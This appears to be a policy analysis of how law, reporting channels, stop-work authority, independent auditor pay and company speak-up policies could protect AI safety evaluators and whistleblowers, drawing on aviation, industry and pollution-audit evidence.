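Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the draft Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would turn leading state laws against retaliation into national standards, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* from Trahan's office (2026). If those standards followed SB 53, staff outside California would gain some protection, but contractors might still have none. The draft would also block state laws on AI model development, including California's, for three years, while preserving laws of general applicability, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). New York's Section 740 would probably survive because it covers every industry.

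### Silencing contracts and arbitration

Protection against dismissal does little for someone who believes a contract forbids them to report. SB 53 bars developers from making or enforcing a contract that prevents covered employees from making protected reports. S.1792 would prevent people from signing away the rights it creates. Neither would cancel an ordinary confidentiality agreement, which could still stop the red-teamer from describing the model to a journalist.

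Gitau and colleagues want S.1792 to forbid companies from discouraging reports, as a rule of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) already does. In July 2024, OpenAI employees complained to the SEC that the company had broken this rule. They alleged that its agreements made them give up whistleblower rewards and get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. Wilson and colleagues reported that the case was unresolved in June 2025. OpenAI said it did not prohibit disclosures to law enforcement, but an employee who had signed such an agreement might not know or believe that.

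Arbitration clauses require workers to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The company may prefer arbitration because it is usually faster and cheaper, but it also keeps evidence out of public view, so colleagues cannot learn whether the company retaliated. S.1792 would let whistleblowers go to court despite such a clause, and the EU directive prevents arbitration agreements from limiting its protections. SB 53 does not address arbitration clauses.

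### Thirty whistleblowers

Few researchers have studied what happens to whistleblowers across many industries. For *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) randomly selected 30 cases from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American charity that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. Beri and Baker typically spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, recording up to 58 details from interviews and news reports.

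| What happened | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Whistleblower sought anonymity | 13% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Career suffered | 43–57% |
| Career benefited | 17–30% |
| Received death threats | At least 13% |
| Had a moral motive | At least 87% |

The ranges reflect missing information. If 13 of 30 careers clearly suffered and the effect on four others is unknown, the true number is between 13 and 17.

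Beri and Baker conclude that an AI whistleblower office should offer protection, anonymity and rewards. Their study shows how badly reporting can turn out, but it is a poor guide to how often it does. It covers famous cases, which probably involve more retaliation than ordinary ones and, as the researchers acknowledge, are less likely to be anonymous. Also, 43% of the cases involved government bodies, some of them intelligence agencies, where a leaker can go to prison.

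A sample of people who spoke up can't show what kept others silent. Suppose 200 people discover wrongdoing and half of them fear retaliation. Ten of the 100 frightened people speak up, compared with 50 of the other 100. A researcher who interviewed only the 60 who spoke would find that 17% had been afraid, and might conclude that fear mattered little, although it had cut reporting among the frightened by four-fifths. In the real sample, fear of retaliation was present in at least 43% of cases, but everyone who felt it had spoken anyway. To measure its effect, researchers would also need to find people who knew of similar wrongdoing and said nothing.

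### Whether protection and rewards work

The best-known study of who exposes corporate fraud is *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales. They examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed about 17% of the cases, more than the SEC or the companies' auditors did. Most of the employees whose names became known said they had been fired, left under pressure, or lost responsibilities.

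In healthcare, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Healthcare companies often bill the US government, and the False Claims Act lets people who expose fraud against the government collect a share of the money it recovers. Dyck, Morse and Zingales argued that these rewards explain much of the difference, but the comparison is only suggestive because healthcare differs from other industries in other ways. They found no increase in the share of frauds exposed by employees after Sarbanes-Oxley strengthened job protection in 2002, though they had only two years of later cases to examine.

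Later studies have used better comparisons. Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos, in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), examined court decisions that made rewards under the False Claims Act easier or harder to get. Larger incentives led to more lawsuits, and the government joined or settled a larger share of them, which suggests that the additional claims were not mostly worthless. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee (2022) studied the SEC's reward programme, which began after the financial crisis and pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties their information produces. They compared companies newly exposed to such rewards with companies that similar state laws already covered, and estimated that the programme reduced accounting fraud by 12% to 22%. The programme also introduced stronger protection for whistleblowers, so the effect of the rewards can't be separated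 from the effect of the protection.

This evidence supports rewards more strongly than protection alone, but rewards would be hard to copy in AI. Nobody can receive a share of a penalty if the danger they report is legal. Even a clear violation of SB 53 carries a maximum penalty of $1 million, so a 30% reward would be at most $300,000, far less than the $2 million that the evaluator in the earlier worked case stood to lose. Lawmakers could pay rewards from a public fund instead, but they would need another way to decide how much to pay for a warning.

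Financial rewards might also weaken people's moral reasons for reporting. Beri and Baker cite a review of experiments in which rewards generally increased reporting, although the evidence on whether they weakened moral motives was mixed. They argue that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and the lawsuits and fraud studies support that view. None of these studies measured whether AI evaluators would report uncertain safety problems, where the main obstacle may be a lack of proof.

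### False reports, leaked secrets and internal channels

Employers worry that a worker who expects to be dismissed for poor performance will make a false report to gain protection. *Whistleblower Protection* (2020), a laboratory experiment by Lydia Mechtenberg, Gerd Muehlheusser and Andreas Roider, suggests that this can happen. When participants could gain protection merely by saying they believed misconduct had occurred, both true and false reports increased. Participants playing prosecutors then had less reason to investigate, which weakened the deterrent to misconduct. Requiring factual evidence reduced these problems.

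A reasonable-belief standard is a sensible compromise for AI law, because it excludes invented reports while leaving room for honest mistakes. Demanding much more evidence would silence people who have only an early warning. Employers with good records can still dismiss poor performers. However, a large number of unhelpful reports is a burden. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 fiscal year and paid awards to only 47 people, though many tips take years to lead to an award.

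Companies also fear that whistleblowers will leak trade secrets. Wilson and colleagues answer that staff can often report the result of a safety test without revealing how the model works, and can give any necessary secrets to officials in confidence. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act already gives immunity to people who do this, but only when they are reporting a suspected violation of the law. It would not protect the red-teamer for disclosing secrets about a model that is dangerous but legal, or for disclosing them to METR even if the danger were illegal.

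Another objection is that staff with a right to approach regulators will bypass managers who could have fixed the problem sooner. In the 30 cases, half of the whistleblowers first told someone inside the organisation, but at least 83% eventually went outside it. This suggests that many people turn to outsiders after their employer fails to act, although the sample included only cases that became public. New York requires employees to notify their employer first, which gives the company a chance to respond but also lets a hostile manager know whom to watch. S.1792 avoids this by protecting internal and external reports equally.

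### Remedies that arrive years later

The Boeing whistleblower John Barnett waited almost four years for the Labor Department to investigate his retaliation complaint. Wilson and colleagues write that another three years passed before his deposition, the formal questioning before a trial. He died by suicide before the deposition was finished. Most cases are shorter and less terrible, but anyone thinking of reporting a danger has to consider how they would live while waiting for a decision.

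The evaluator in the earlier worked case valued reporting at $60,000, put the chance of reprisal at 5%, and stood to lose $2,000,000. Suppose a new law promises to repay the full loss, but the evaluator sees a 30% chance of winning after seven years and discounts future money at about 10% a year. The promised repayment is then worth about $308,000 today (0.3 × $2,000,000 ÷ 1.1⁷). This lowers the expected cost of speaking from $105,000 to about $90,000, so the evaluator stays silent because the cost still exceeds the $60,000 value of reporting.

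| Effect of the law | Expected cost of speaking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No law | $105,000 | Stays silent |
| 30% chance of full repayment after seven years | About $90,000 | Stays silent |
| 60% chance of full repayment after one year | About $50,000 | Speaks |
| No repayment, but the law halves the chance of reprisal | $55,000 | Speaks |

These figures are invented, and they leave out the legal fees a worker may have to pay while waiting. They show why a slow remedy can still help if it frightens employers. A company that expects to pay millions may retaliate less often, which helps the evaluator immediately, without going to court. But California's $10,000 fine is unlikely to have this effect by itself. Staff also have to notice that the company has become more careful.

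Some losses would be hard to repay even if cases moved quickly. Gitau and colleagues point out that courts have not settled whether compensation covers unvested shares, which may be worth more than an AI researcher's salary. S.1792 also has no provision on immigration status. A foreign researcher on a common American work visa usually has about 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor or leave the country, but the Labor Department would have 180 days to handle the complaint before the researcher could go to court.

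An early court order could prevent some of this harm. SB 53 already allows judges to grant one, and Gitau and colleagues want S.1792 to do the same when there is reasonable cause to suspect retaliation. They also propose treating any punishment within 90 days of a report as retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. That would make an early order easier to get, but some employers might wait until the 90 days have passed before retaliating.

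Quieter reprisals would still be hard to prove under any of these rules. One AI employee in an anonymous survey that Wilson and colleagues quote expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". If a manager stops inviting an evaluator to planning meetings, the evaluator may be unable to show that anything happened, let alone why. Another respondent did not know that any government channel existed. SB 53 requires developers to give staff written notice of their rights every year, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). The notices should make such unawareness less common in California.

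## Reporting channels, stopping powers and independent auditor pay

A whistleblower law usually helps people only after their employer has punished them. Organisations can also reduce the risk of punishment beforehand, for example by letting staff report to someone who has no power over them or by preventing a company from dismissing its auditor. These arrangements affect different parts of the decision to speak up.

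| Arrangement | Chance of reprisal | Cost of a reprisal | Chance of being heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential reporting | Lower if nobody can guess the source | Lower if the reporter gets immunity | Higher if the recipient can send out warnings |
| Authority to stop work | Lower if people stop work often | Mostly unchanged | High at first, because the work has stopped |
| Independent choice and payment of auditors | Lower, because the client can't dismiss the auditor | Lower, because the fee doesn't depend on pleasing the client | Higher only if somebody acts on the audits |
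| Employment safeguards | Lower if a dismissal needs outside review | Lower if pay continues during the review | Higher with direct access to the board |

### NASA's reporting system for aviation

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain near Washington, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots but had no system for warning those at other airlines. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) describes how the crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began operating in April 1976.

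Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others in aviation can report mistakes and hazards to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The FAA pays for the system but asked NASA to run it. According to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article by AOPA, an American pilots' association, the FAA recognised that people would not trust a reporting system run by the agency that could punish them. NASA also forbids the system's analysts from holding continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline.

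The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the rules for handling reports. Each form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA can use the strip to contact the reporter with questions, then stamps it with the date and returns it without keeping a copy. Analysts delete anything else that could identify the people involved. The FAA promises not to seek the reports or use them to punish anyone.

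The FAA may still learn about a violation from another source. A pilot who has already reported it to NASA can then produce the stamped strip and avoid a fine or a suspended licence, on four conditions:

1. The violation was accidental.
2. It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
3. The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
4. The pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it.

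This limited immunity gives a pilot who has made a mistake a selfish reason to report it, though the FAA can still record a violation.

NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the reporter's name attached. A similar system for AI would therefore best protect people who give early warnings. It would have covered an OpenAI employee who reported the lack of monitoring before July 2026, but it might not have covered one who reported the break-in at Hugging Face, because that was possibly a crime.

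NASA now receives more than 10,000 reports in a typical month and has received over 2.3 million so far. It has sent more than 8,150 alerts to organisations that could fix a problem, or about one for every 280 reports. According to the FAA, nobody has breached a reporter's confidentiality under NASA's management. This record suggests that people trust the system, but NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents it has prevented. NASA also warns that some groups are more willing to report than others, so the number of reports about a hazard is only a minimum count of how often it occurred.

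Pilots often report their own mistakes, and the FAA can promise not to punish them. An AI evaluator is more likely to report an employer's mistake, and a regulator's promise of immunity does not stop the employer from retaliating. Confidentiality is therefore more useful to the evaluator than immunity.

### Why anonymity is weak in a small team

Airline and air taxi pilots sent NASA 4,695 reports in February 2026, so an airline would struggle to work out who wrote a particular report once NASA had removed the identifying details. But a report about a strange result in an unreleased AI model may have only three possible authors.

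Suppose the evaluator in the earlier worked case faces a 5% chance of reprisal if the manager knows who made the report, which is enough to keep the evaluator silent. If three people could have written the report and the manager guesses at random, the evaluator's risk falls to about 1.7%, which is low enough for the evaluator to report. But if the technical details point to the evaluator and the manager is 70% likely to guess correctly, the risk is 3.5% and the evaluator stays silent.

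Removing those details may not solve the problem, because a vaguer report is less persuasive. If the vagueness halves the chance that anyone acts, the expected benefit of reporting falls from $60,000 to $30,000. Even at a 1.7% risk of reprisal, the expected cost is about $38,000, so the evaluator still says nothing. The manager may also punish the wrong person, or shut all three out of future work.

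An intermediary can help if it knows who the reporter is and keeps that secret, as NASA does while it has the identification strip. It can ask the evaluator for evidence and judge the concern without passing on every detail. It could also wait for similar reports from several companies before issuing a warning. That would hide the source better, but the delay could be dangerous if the company was about to release the model.

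### Company hotlines

Since 2002, American public companies have had to provide a confidential way to report accounting problems, and many accept reports on other subjects through the same hotline. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 companies and found that companies with more reports later had fewer lawsuits and government fines, and paid less when they had them.

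The two researchers gave lawsuit figures from an earlier version of the study in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018). Companies whose hotline use was one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) higher had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements over the next three years. They did not have more whistleblowers going to regulators.

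Companies with more reports faced fewer lawsuits, which suggests that managers used some reports to fix problems early. If the number of reports mainly reflected how much was wrong at a company, these companies should have faced more lawsuits. But well-run companies may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits for other reasons. The researchers found that companies with weaker corporate governance used their hotlines less, and they did not randomly assign better hotlines to companies.

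The reports were also very different from most AI safety concerns. About 55% were about personnel matters such as harassment or discrimination, and only 8% were about workplace safety. Someone in human resources can investigate a harassment complaint without knowing how a language model works. An AI company's hotline would need an independent technical expert. Otherwise, the person who answers it may have to ask the manager whose decision the caller is questioning.

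### The right to stop work

Stop-work authority lets any worker halt an operation they think is unsafe, without penalty and without first persuading a manager. The promise of no penalty should reduce the personal risk of being wrong. The US Interior Department, which uses aircraft for work such as fighting wildfires, applies the idea to flying. The Office of Aviation Services' *Safety Summary and Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes refusing a risk as both a right and a responsibility of everyone involved in the department's flights. Making it a responsibility helps reluctant workers, who can tell annoyed colleagues that they had to refuse.

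Workers who have the right to stop unsafe work may still not use it. Everyone on the Deepwater Horizon, an oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico, had this right. On 20 April 2010, a pressure test indicated that oil and gas could be leaking into the well. Crew members discussed the result, accepted a mistaken explanation for it and carried on. The well blew out that night and 11 people died. Federal investigators later listed the failure to stop work among the contributing causes.

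Fear may have played a part. In a survey of the rig's crew a few weeks earlier, 46% of respondents thought that some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. But the people who interpreted the pressure test seem to have convinced themselves that the well was safe, and people who don't recognise a danger won't use their right to stop work.

Assembly-line workers at Toyota can pull a cord when they notice a fault. This calls a team leader, and the line stops only if the two cannot fix the problem before the car reaches the next work area. Pulling the cord is therefore a request for help, and a false alarm causes little disruption. In 2007 the BBC reported that workers at Toyota's factory in Kentucky pulled the cord about 2,000 times a week, while workers at a new Ford truck factory in Michigan pulled theirs twice a week. The BBC attributed the difference to generations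 of mistrust between Ford's workers and managers. The factories differed in other ways too, but Ford's workers probably noticed more problems than they reported.

Stopping work is safer for the person who does it when it happens often. Much of the workforce at the Kentucky factory pulled the cord, so a manager could not treat everyone who did so as a troublemaker. At the Ford factory, each pull would have stood out. An AI company could make stopping routine too by letting any evaluator pause a test for an hour while a colleague checks a strange result. It could also hold drills. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that NVIDIA, the AI chipmaker, promises regular safety drills in its safety framework.

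### Automatic stops

An automatic trigger protects people further because nobody has to decide to stop. If a company's rules block a model's release until it passes a particular test, an evaluator only has to record a failure, and a manager who wants to go ahead has to justify an exception. At NASA before the Columbia disaster, by contrast, the engineers had to make the case for stopping.

These triggers need precise thresholds, which most AI companies have not published. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' safety frameworks, the policies in which companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks, from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria. Eight companies scored 10% or less for setting numerical limits on dangerous capabilities. Several used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much uplift would be meaningful, so an evaluator would still have to argue that a model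 had crossed the threshold.

The companies' promises to stop development are also weak. None scored above 50% for a clear policy of halting development when safeguards prove inadequate. Anthropic was one of four companies that scored 50%, but the assessment covered a 2025 version of its framework. In February 2026, Anthropic published a new version that dropped its promise to pause even if competitors did not, and explained its reasons at length.

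People can also turn off an automatic system that gives too many false alarms. The Deepwater Horizon's chief electronics technician, Mike Williams, testified that the rig's general alarm no longer sounded automatically because managers did not want false alarms to wake the crew. Transocean, which owned the rig, said the arrangement followed accepted maritime practice. If an AI company sets its trigger thresholds too low, its staff may be tempted to disable the triggers too. Requiring a senior person outside the project to approve and record any change to a trigger would at least make it harder to disable one quietly.

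### The Gujarat audit experiment

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could cause serious pollution must have an annual environmental audit. Under rules introduced in 1996, the factories chose and paid their own auditors. By the late 2000s, the auditors, the factories and the state's pollution regulator all considered the results unreliable. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a typical factory cost about 40,000. Some auditors were probably inventing measurements.

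Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. They took 473 factories and randomly selected about half of them for four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
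3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000.

At the other factories, auditors worked under the old system. The researchers also had some of those factories' measurements repeated to compare how honest the two groups of audits were.

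| Outcome | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | About 29% | About 5% |
| Dust readings that auditors reported as just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just below the limit when engineers repeated them | 19% | 14% |

The new system reduced false reports by about 80%, but auditors were still reporting suspiciously many results just below the limit.

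Average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. When Duflo and colleagues limited the effect of extreme readings from a few factories, the estimated reduction was between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They had reason to think the extreme readings were genuine, so the 0.21 estimate may be right.

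The factories probably cleaned up because the regulator was willing to act on honest audits. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of them. An honest audit of an AI company would have less effect if nobody could impose a comparable penalty.

### What each change contributed

The researchers had too few factories to test the changes separately, so all the selected factories got the whole package. The experiment therefore cannot show how much each change contributed to the improvement, though some of the researchers' other comparisons offer clues.

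| Change | Evidence of its own effect |
|---|---|
| Random choice of auditor | No separate estimate |
| Fixed pay from a central fund | No separate estimate, but higher income alone did not make auditors honest |
| Repeated measurements | Tentative: auditors whose work engineers had recently checked became more accurate at factories under the old system |
| Pay for accuracy | Fairly strong: auditors reported more pollution as soon as it began |

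Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the factories under the new one. This makes it unlikely that the new system simply attracted more honest auditors. It also means that higher pay did not make auditors honest everywhere they worked.

Auditors in the new system were already reporting higher readings in the first year, before the fourth change began, so the first three changes together had some effect. When accuracy started to affect auditors' pay, reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations compared with the other group. The timing fits well with the payments causing this jump, but the researchers did not randomly choose when to introduce them, so something else could have changed at the same time.

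Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on each other. If a factory can choose its auditor, a central fund may still pay the most lenient one. If nobody repeats the measurements, a factory can bribe even a randomly chosen auditor. So a reformer who copies only one change can't expect an 80% reduction in false reports.

The experiment is strong evidence that auditors respond to whoever controls their income, but it is less direct evidence about fear, because the new system reduced the reward for both self-censorship and fraud. Some auditors may have softened a true reading to keep a client, while others seem to have sold certificates without doing the work.

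3ie, which funds evaluations of development projects, reports in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* that the regulator took part in the study from the start and approved the changes being tested. In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment of auditors for the state's audit scheme.

### Applying the results to AI audits

Brundage and colleagues included several similar ideas in their January 2026 proposal for auditing leading AI companies. They would require auditors to disclose their financial ties and standardise the terms of audits so that companies could not seek out a lenient auditor. People moving between auditing and the AI industry would have to wait before starting their new jobs.

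They also want a non-profit organisation to oversee the auditors, like the board that inspects the accountants of American public companies. The organisation could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and might serve some of the same purpose as the repeated measurements in Gujarat. They are less specific about payment, and call for urgent work on ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Random assignment is not among their eight recommended next steps.

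In a simple version, AI developers would pay into a common fund. An independent body would choose an auditor from a list of qualified organisations, pay it a fixed fee and have a second team repeat some of the tests. METR relies on donations, so developers already have no control over its pay, but they can still choose whether to invite it.

Random assignment would be difficult while only a handful of organisations can evaluate the most advanced models. Some of them may be unsuitable for a particular audit because they specialise in another area, such as cyberattacks, or have too many friends at the company. If only two auditors qualify, both will expect to work with the developer again and may want to stay on good terms with it. Random assignment would protect honest auditors better as more organisations entered the field.

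AI audits are also harder to repeat than the pollution audits in Gujarat, where a second team usually measured the same pollutants in the same places about ten days later. An AI auditor can repeat a test if the developer has kept the model and the records, but no instrument can measure whether the developer has enough evidence to rule out misalignment. Paying auditors for agreeing with a second auditor could even discourage them from reporting a danger that the second was likely to miss.

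Independent pay also would not give auditors access to information or protect their reports from interference. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, from audits that depend heavily on what the company provides to audits that could rule out significant deception. They consider the two highest levels impossible for now. Stelling and colleagues looked for a promise to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference, and all 12 companies scored 0%. Some companies have since allowed critical reports, as Anthropic did with METR, but an evaluator would be safer with a promise made before the company knew the findings.

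### Safeguards for safety staff

An AI company could make its own safety staff harder to punish in several ways.

| Safeguard | What it changes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Outside review before a dismissal | Lowers the chance of reprisal | The company chooses a friendly reviewer or withholds evidence |
| Written reasons | Makes a false explanation riskier for the company | Lawyers write something too vague to check |
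| Fixed terms of employment | Lower the chance of dismissal during the term | Staff become cautious as renewal approaches |
| Direct access to the board | Raises the chance of being heard | The board defers to the chief executive |
| Agreed rules for talking to evaluators | Make it clearer what staff may say | The rules are too narrow, or managers ignore them |

An outside review would be most useful in disputes like the one over Ryan Beiermeister, whom OpenAI fired after she opposed a planned product. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove whether that dismissal was retaliation, and argue that the uncertainty itself sends a message to other employees. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that OpenAI's dismissals in October show the danger of relying on companies to regulate themselves. A reviewer could examine confidential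 evidence and tell other employees whether it supported the company's reasons, without disclosing the evidence.

The company would still need to act quickly against someone who might be stealing a model. It could suspend the person's access immediately but keep paying them and vesting their shares until the review was finished. An innocent employee would then lose much less, and the company would have less reason to rush.

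Other fields have similar rules, because an employer has a motive to punish someone whose work is to object. Under EU banking law, a bank cannot remove its head of risk management without approval from the part of the board that supervises management. The EU's data-protection law forbids companies to dismiss or penalise a data protection officer for doing the job, and requires the officer to report directly to the highest level of management.

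A legal requirement to give reasons can still fail to protect overseers from dismissal. American law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general, an official who investigates a government agency from within. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without doing so. In September, a federal judge ruled that the dismissals broke the law but did not reinstate the inspectors general, partly because the president could give notice and dismiss them again.

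Fixed terms work best when they are long and non-renewable. Members of the European Central Bank's executive board, for example, serve a single eight-year term, so they don't have to worry about reappointment. Few AI researchers would want to commit to one company for eight years, and most companies would not want to keep a poor researcher that long. A three-year term might be more practical, but the company would also have to protect the researcher's budget and computing power. Otherwise, it could sideline the researcher without dismissing them.

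Direct access to the board is safer if people use it routinely, because an evaluator who asks for a private meeting with a director attracts more attention than one who attends a regular quarterly meeting. Directors also need power over safety decisions. OpenAI scored 90% for board oversight in the assessment by Stelling and colleagues because its framework lets a board committee review safety decisions and lets the board reverse them. The score does not measure how often the board has reversed a decision, or whether a junior evaluator could get a private meeting.

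Rules for talking to evaluators would address the uncertainty that followed the dismissals of METR's contacts at OpenAI. Before an investigation begins, the company and the evaluator could agree on which subjects staff may discuss, how to share documents, and whom to ask when unsure. The company could also promise not to punish employees for honest mistakes they report promptly, much as the FAA does for pilots. That promise would not cover deliberate leaks of a model's design.

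Nobody appears to have tested these safeguards at an AI company. The case for them rests on reasoning about incentives and on experience in other industries. A safeguard that works for a bank may be too slow for a company that releases a new model every few weeks.

### The companies' speak-up policies

AI companies have policies for staff who raise concerns, but outsiders can't read most of them. Anthropic and xAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that they had policies but kept them private, according to the institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025). AIWI's *AI Companies* lists OpenAI as the only one of six developers whose policy and reporting system are public.

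The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored companies' whistleblowing policies out of 10, partly from information the companies supplied in the institute's survey. Stelling and colleagues separately scored what each company's safety framework promised to people who speak up.

| Company | Average policy score | Score for who is covered | Score for ease of access | Speak-up score for the safety framework |
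|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 4.9 | 10 | 2 | 25% or lower |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 3 | 10 | 25% |
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 10 | 0 | 90% |
| Meta | 2.2 | 2 | 8 | 25% or lower |
| xAI | 1.0 | 2 | 0 | 75% |

The two assessments disagree so much about xAI because they looked at different documents. xAI's safety framework promises to protect people who report violations, including those who warn the government about an imminent threat to the public. The institute had little else to assess. OpenAI, by contrast, publishes a detailed policy, but its framework does not promise to protect staff from retaliation if they report violations.

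The score for who a policy covers is especially relevant to red-teamers, many of whom are contractors. A policy had to cover contractors, suppliers and former employees as well as current staff to get full marks. Google's and Anthropic's policies did, while OpenAI's, Meta's and xAI's scored 3 or less.

Anthropic's framework contained the most detailed commitments of the five. Staff could anonymously report violations to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the framework, and reports about that officer could go to the board. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. These commitments come from the 2025 version, so the 90% score may not apply to the current one.

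The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) reported that Anthropic had not made its full whistleblowing policy public by November 2025 but planned to share more. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported that the company was preparing to publish the policy. If the policy were published, contractors and former staff could check whether it covered them without asking the company, since asking could reveal that they had something to report.

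Good internal channels could catch many concerns early. According to *Call on AI Companies*, a LessWrong post urging companies to publish their policies, three-quarters of the people who received SEC whistleblower awards had first tried to raise the problem inside their organisation.

A written policy doesn't show that anyone uses it or that the company follows it. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without the usual report on its testing, although the company had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. A company with a policy can still treat critics harshly. In 2025 an arbitrator temporarily barred Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, from promoting her critical memoir after Meta sought to enforce a non-disparagement agreement. She was not an AI evaluator, but an evaluator at Meta might take her case as a warning.

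None of the six companies that AIWI examined publishes the results of its reporting system. A company could disclose how many safety reports it received, how long it took to answer them, how many led to a change, and how many of the people who made them later complained of retaliation. If it received only three reports a year, those numbers might identify someone. To reduce that risk, several companies could give their figures to an independent body, which could publish combined figures and privately ask the people who made reports whether they would use the system again.
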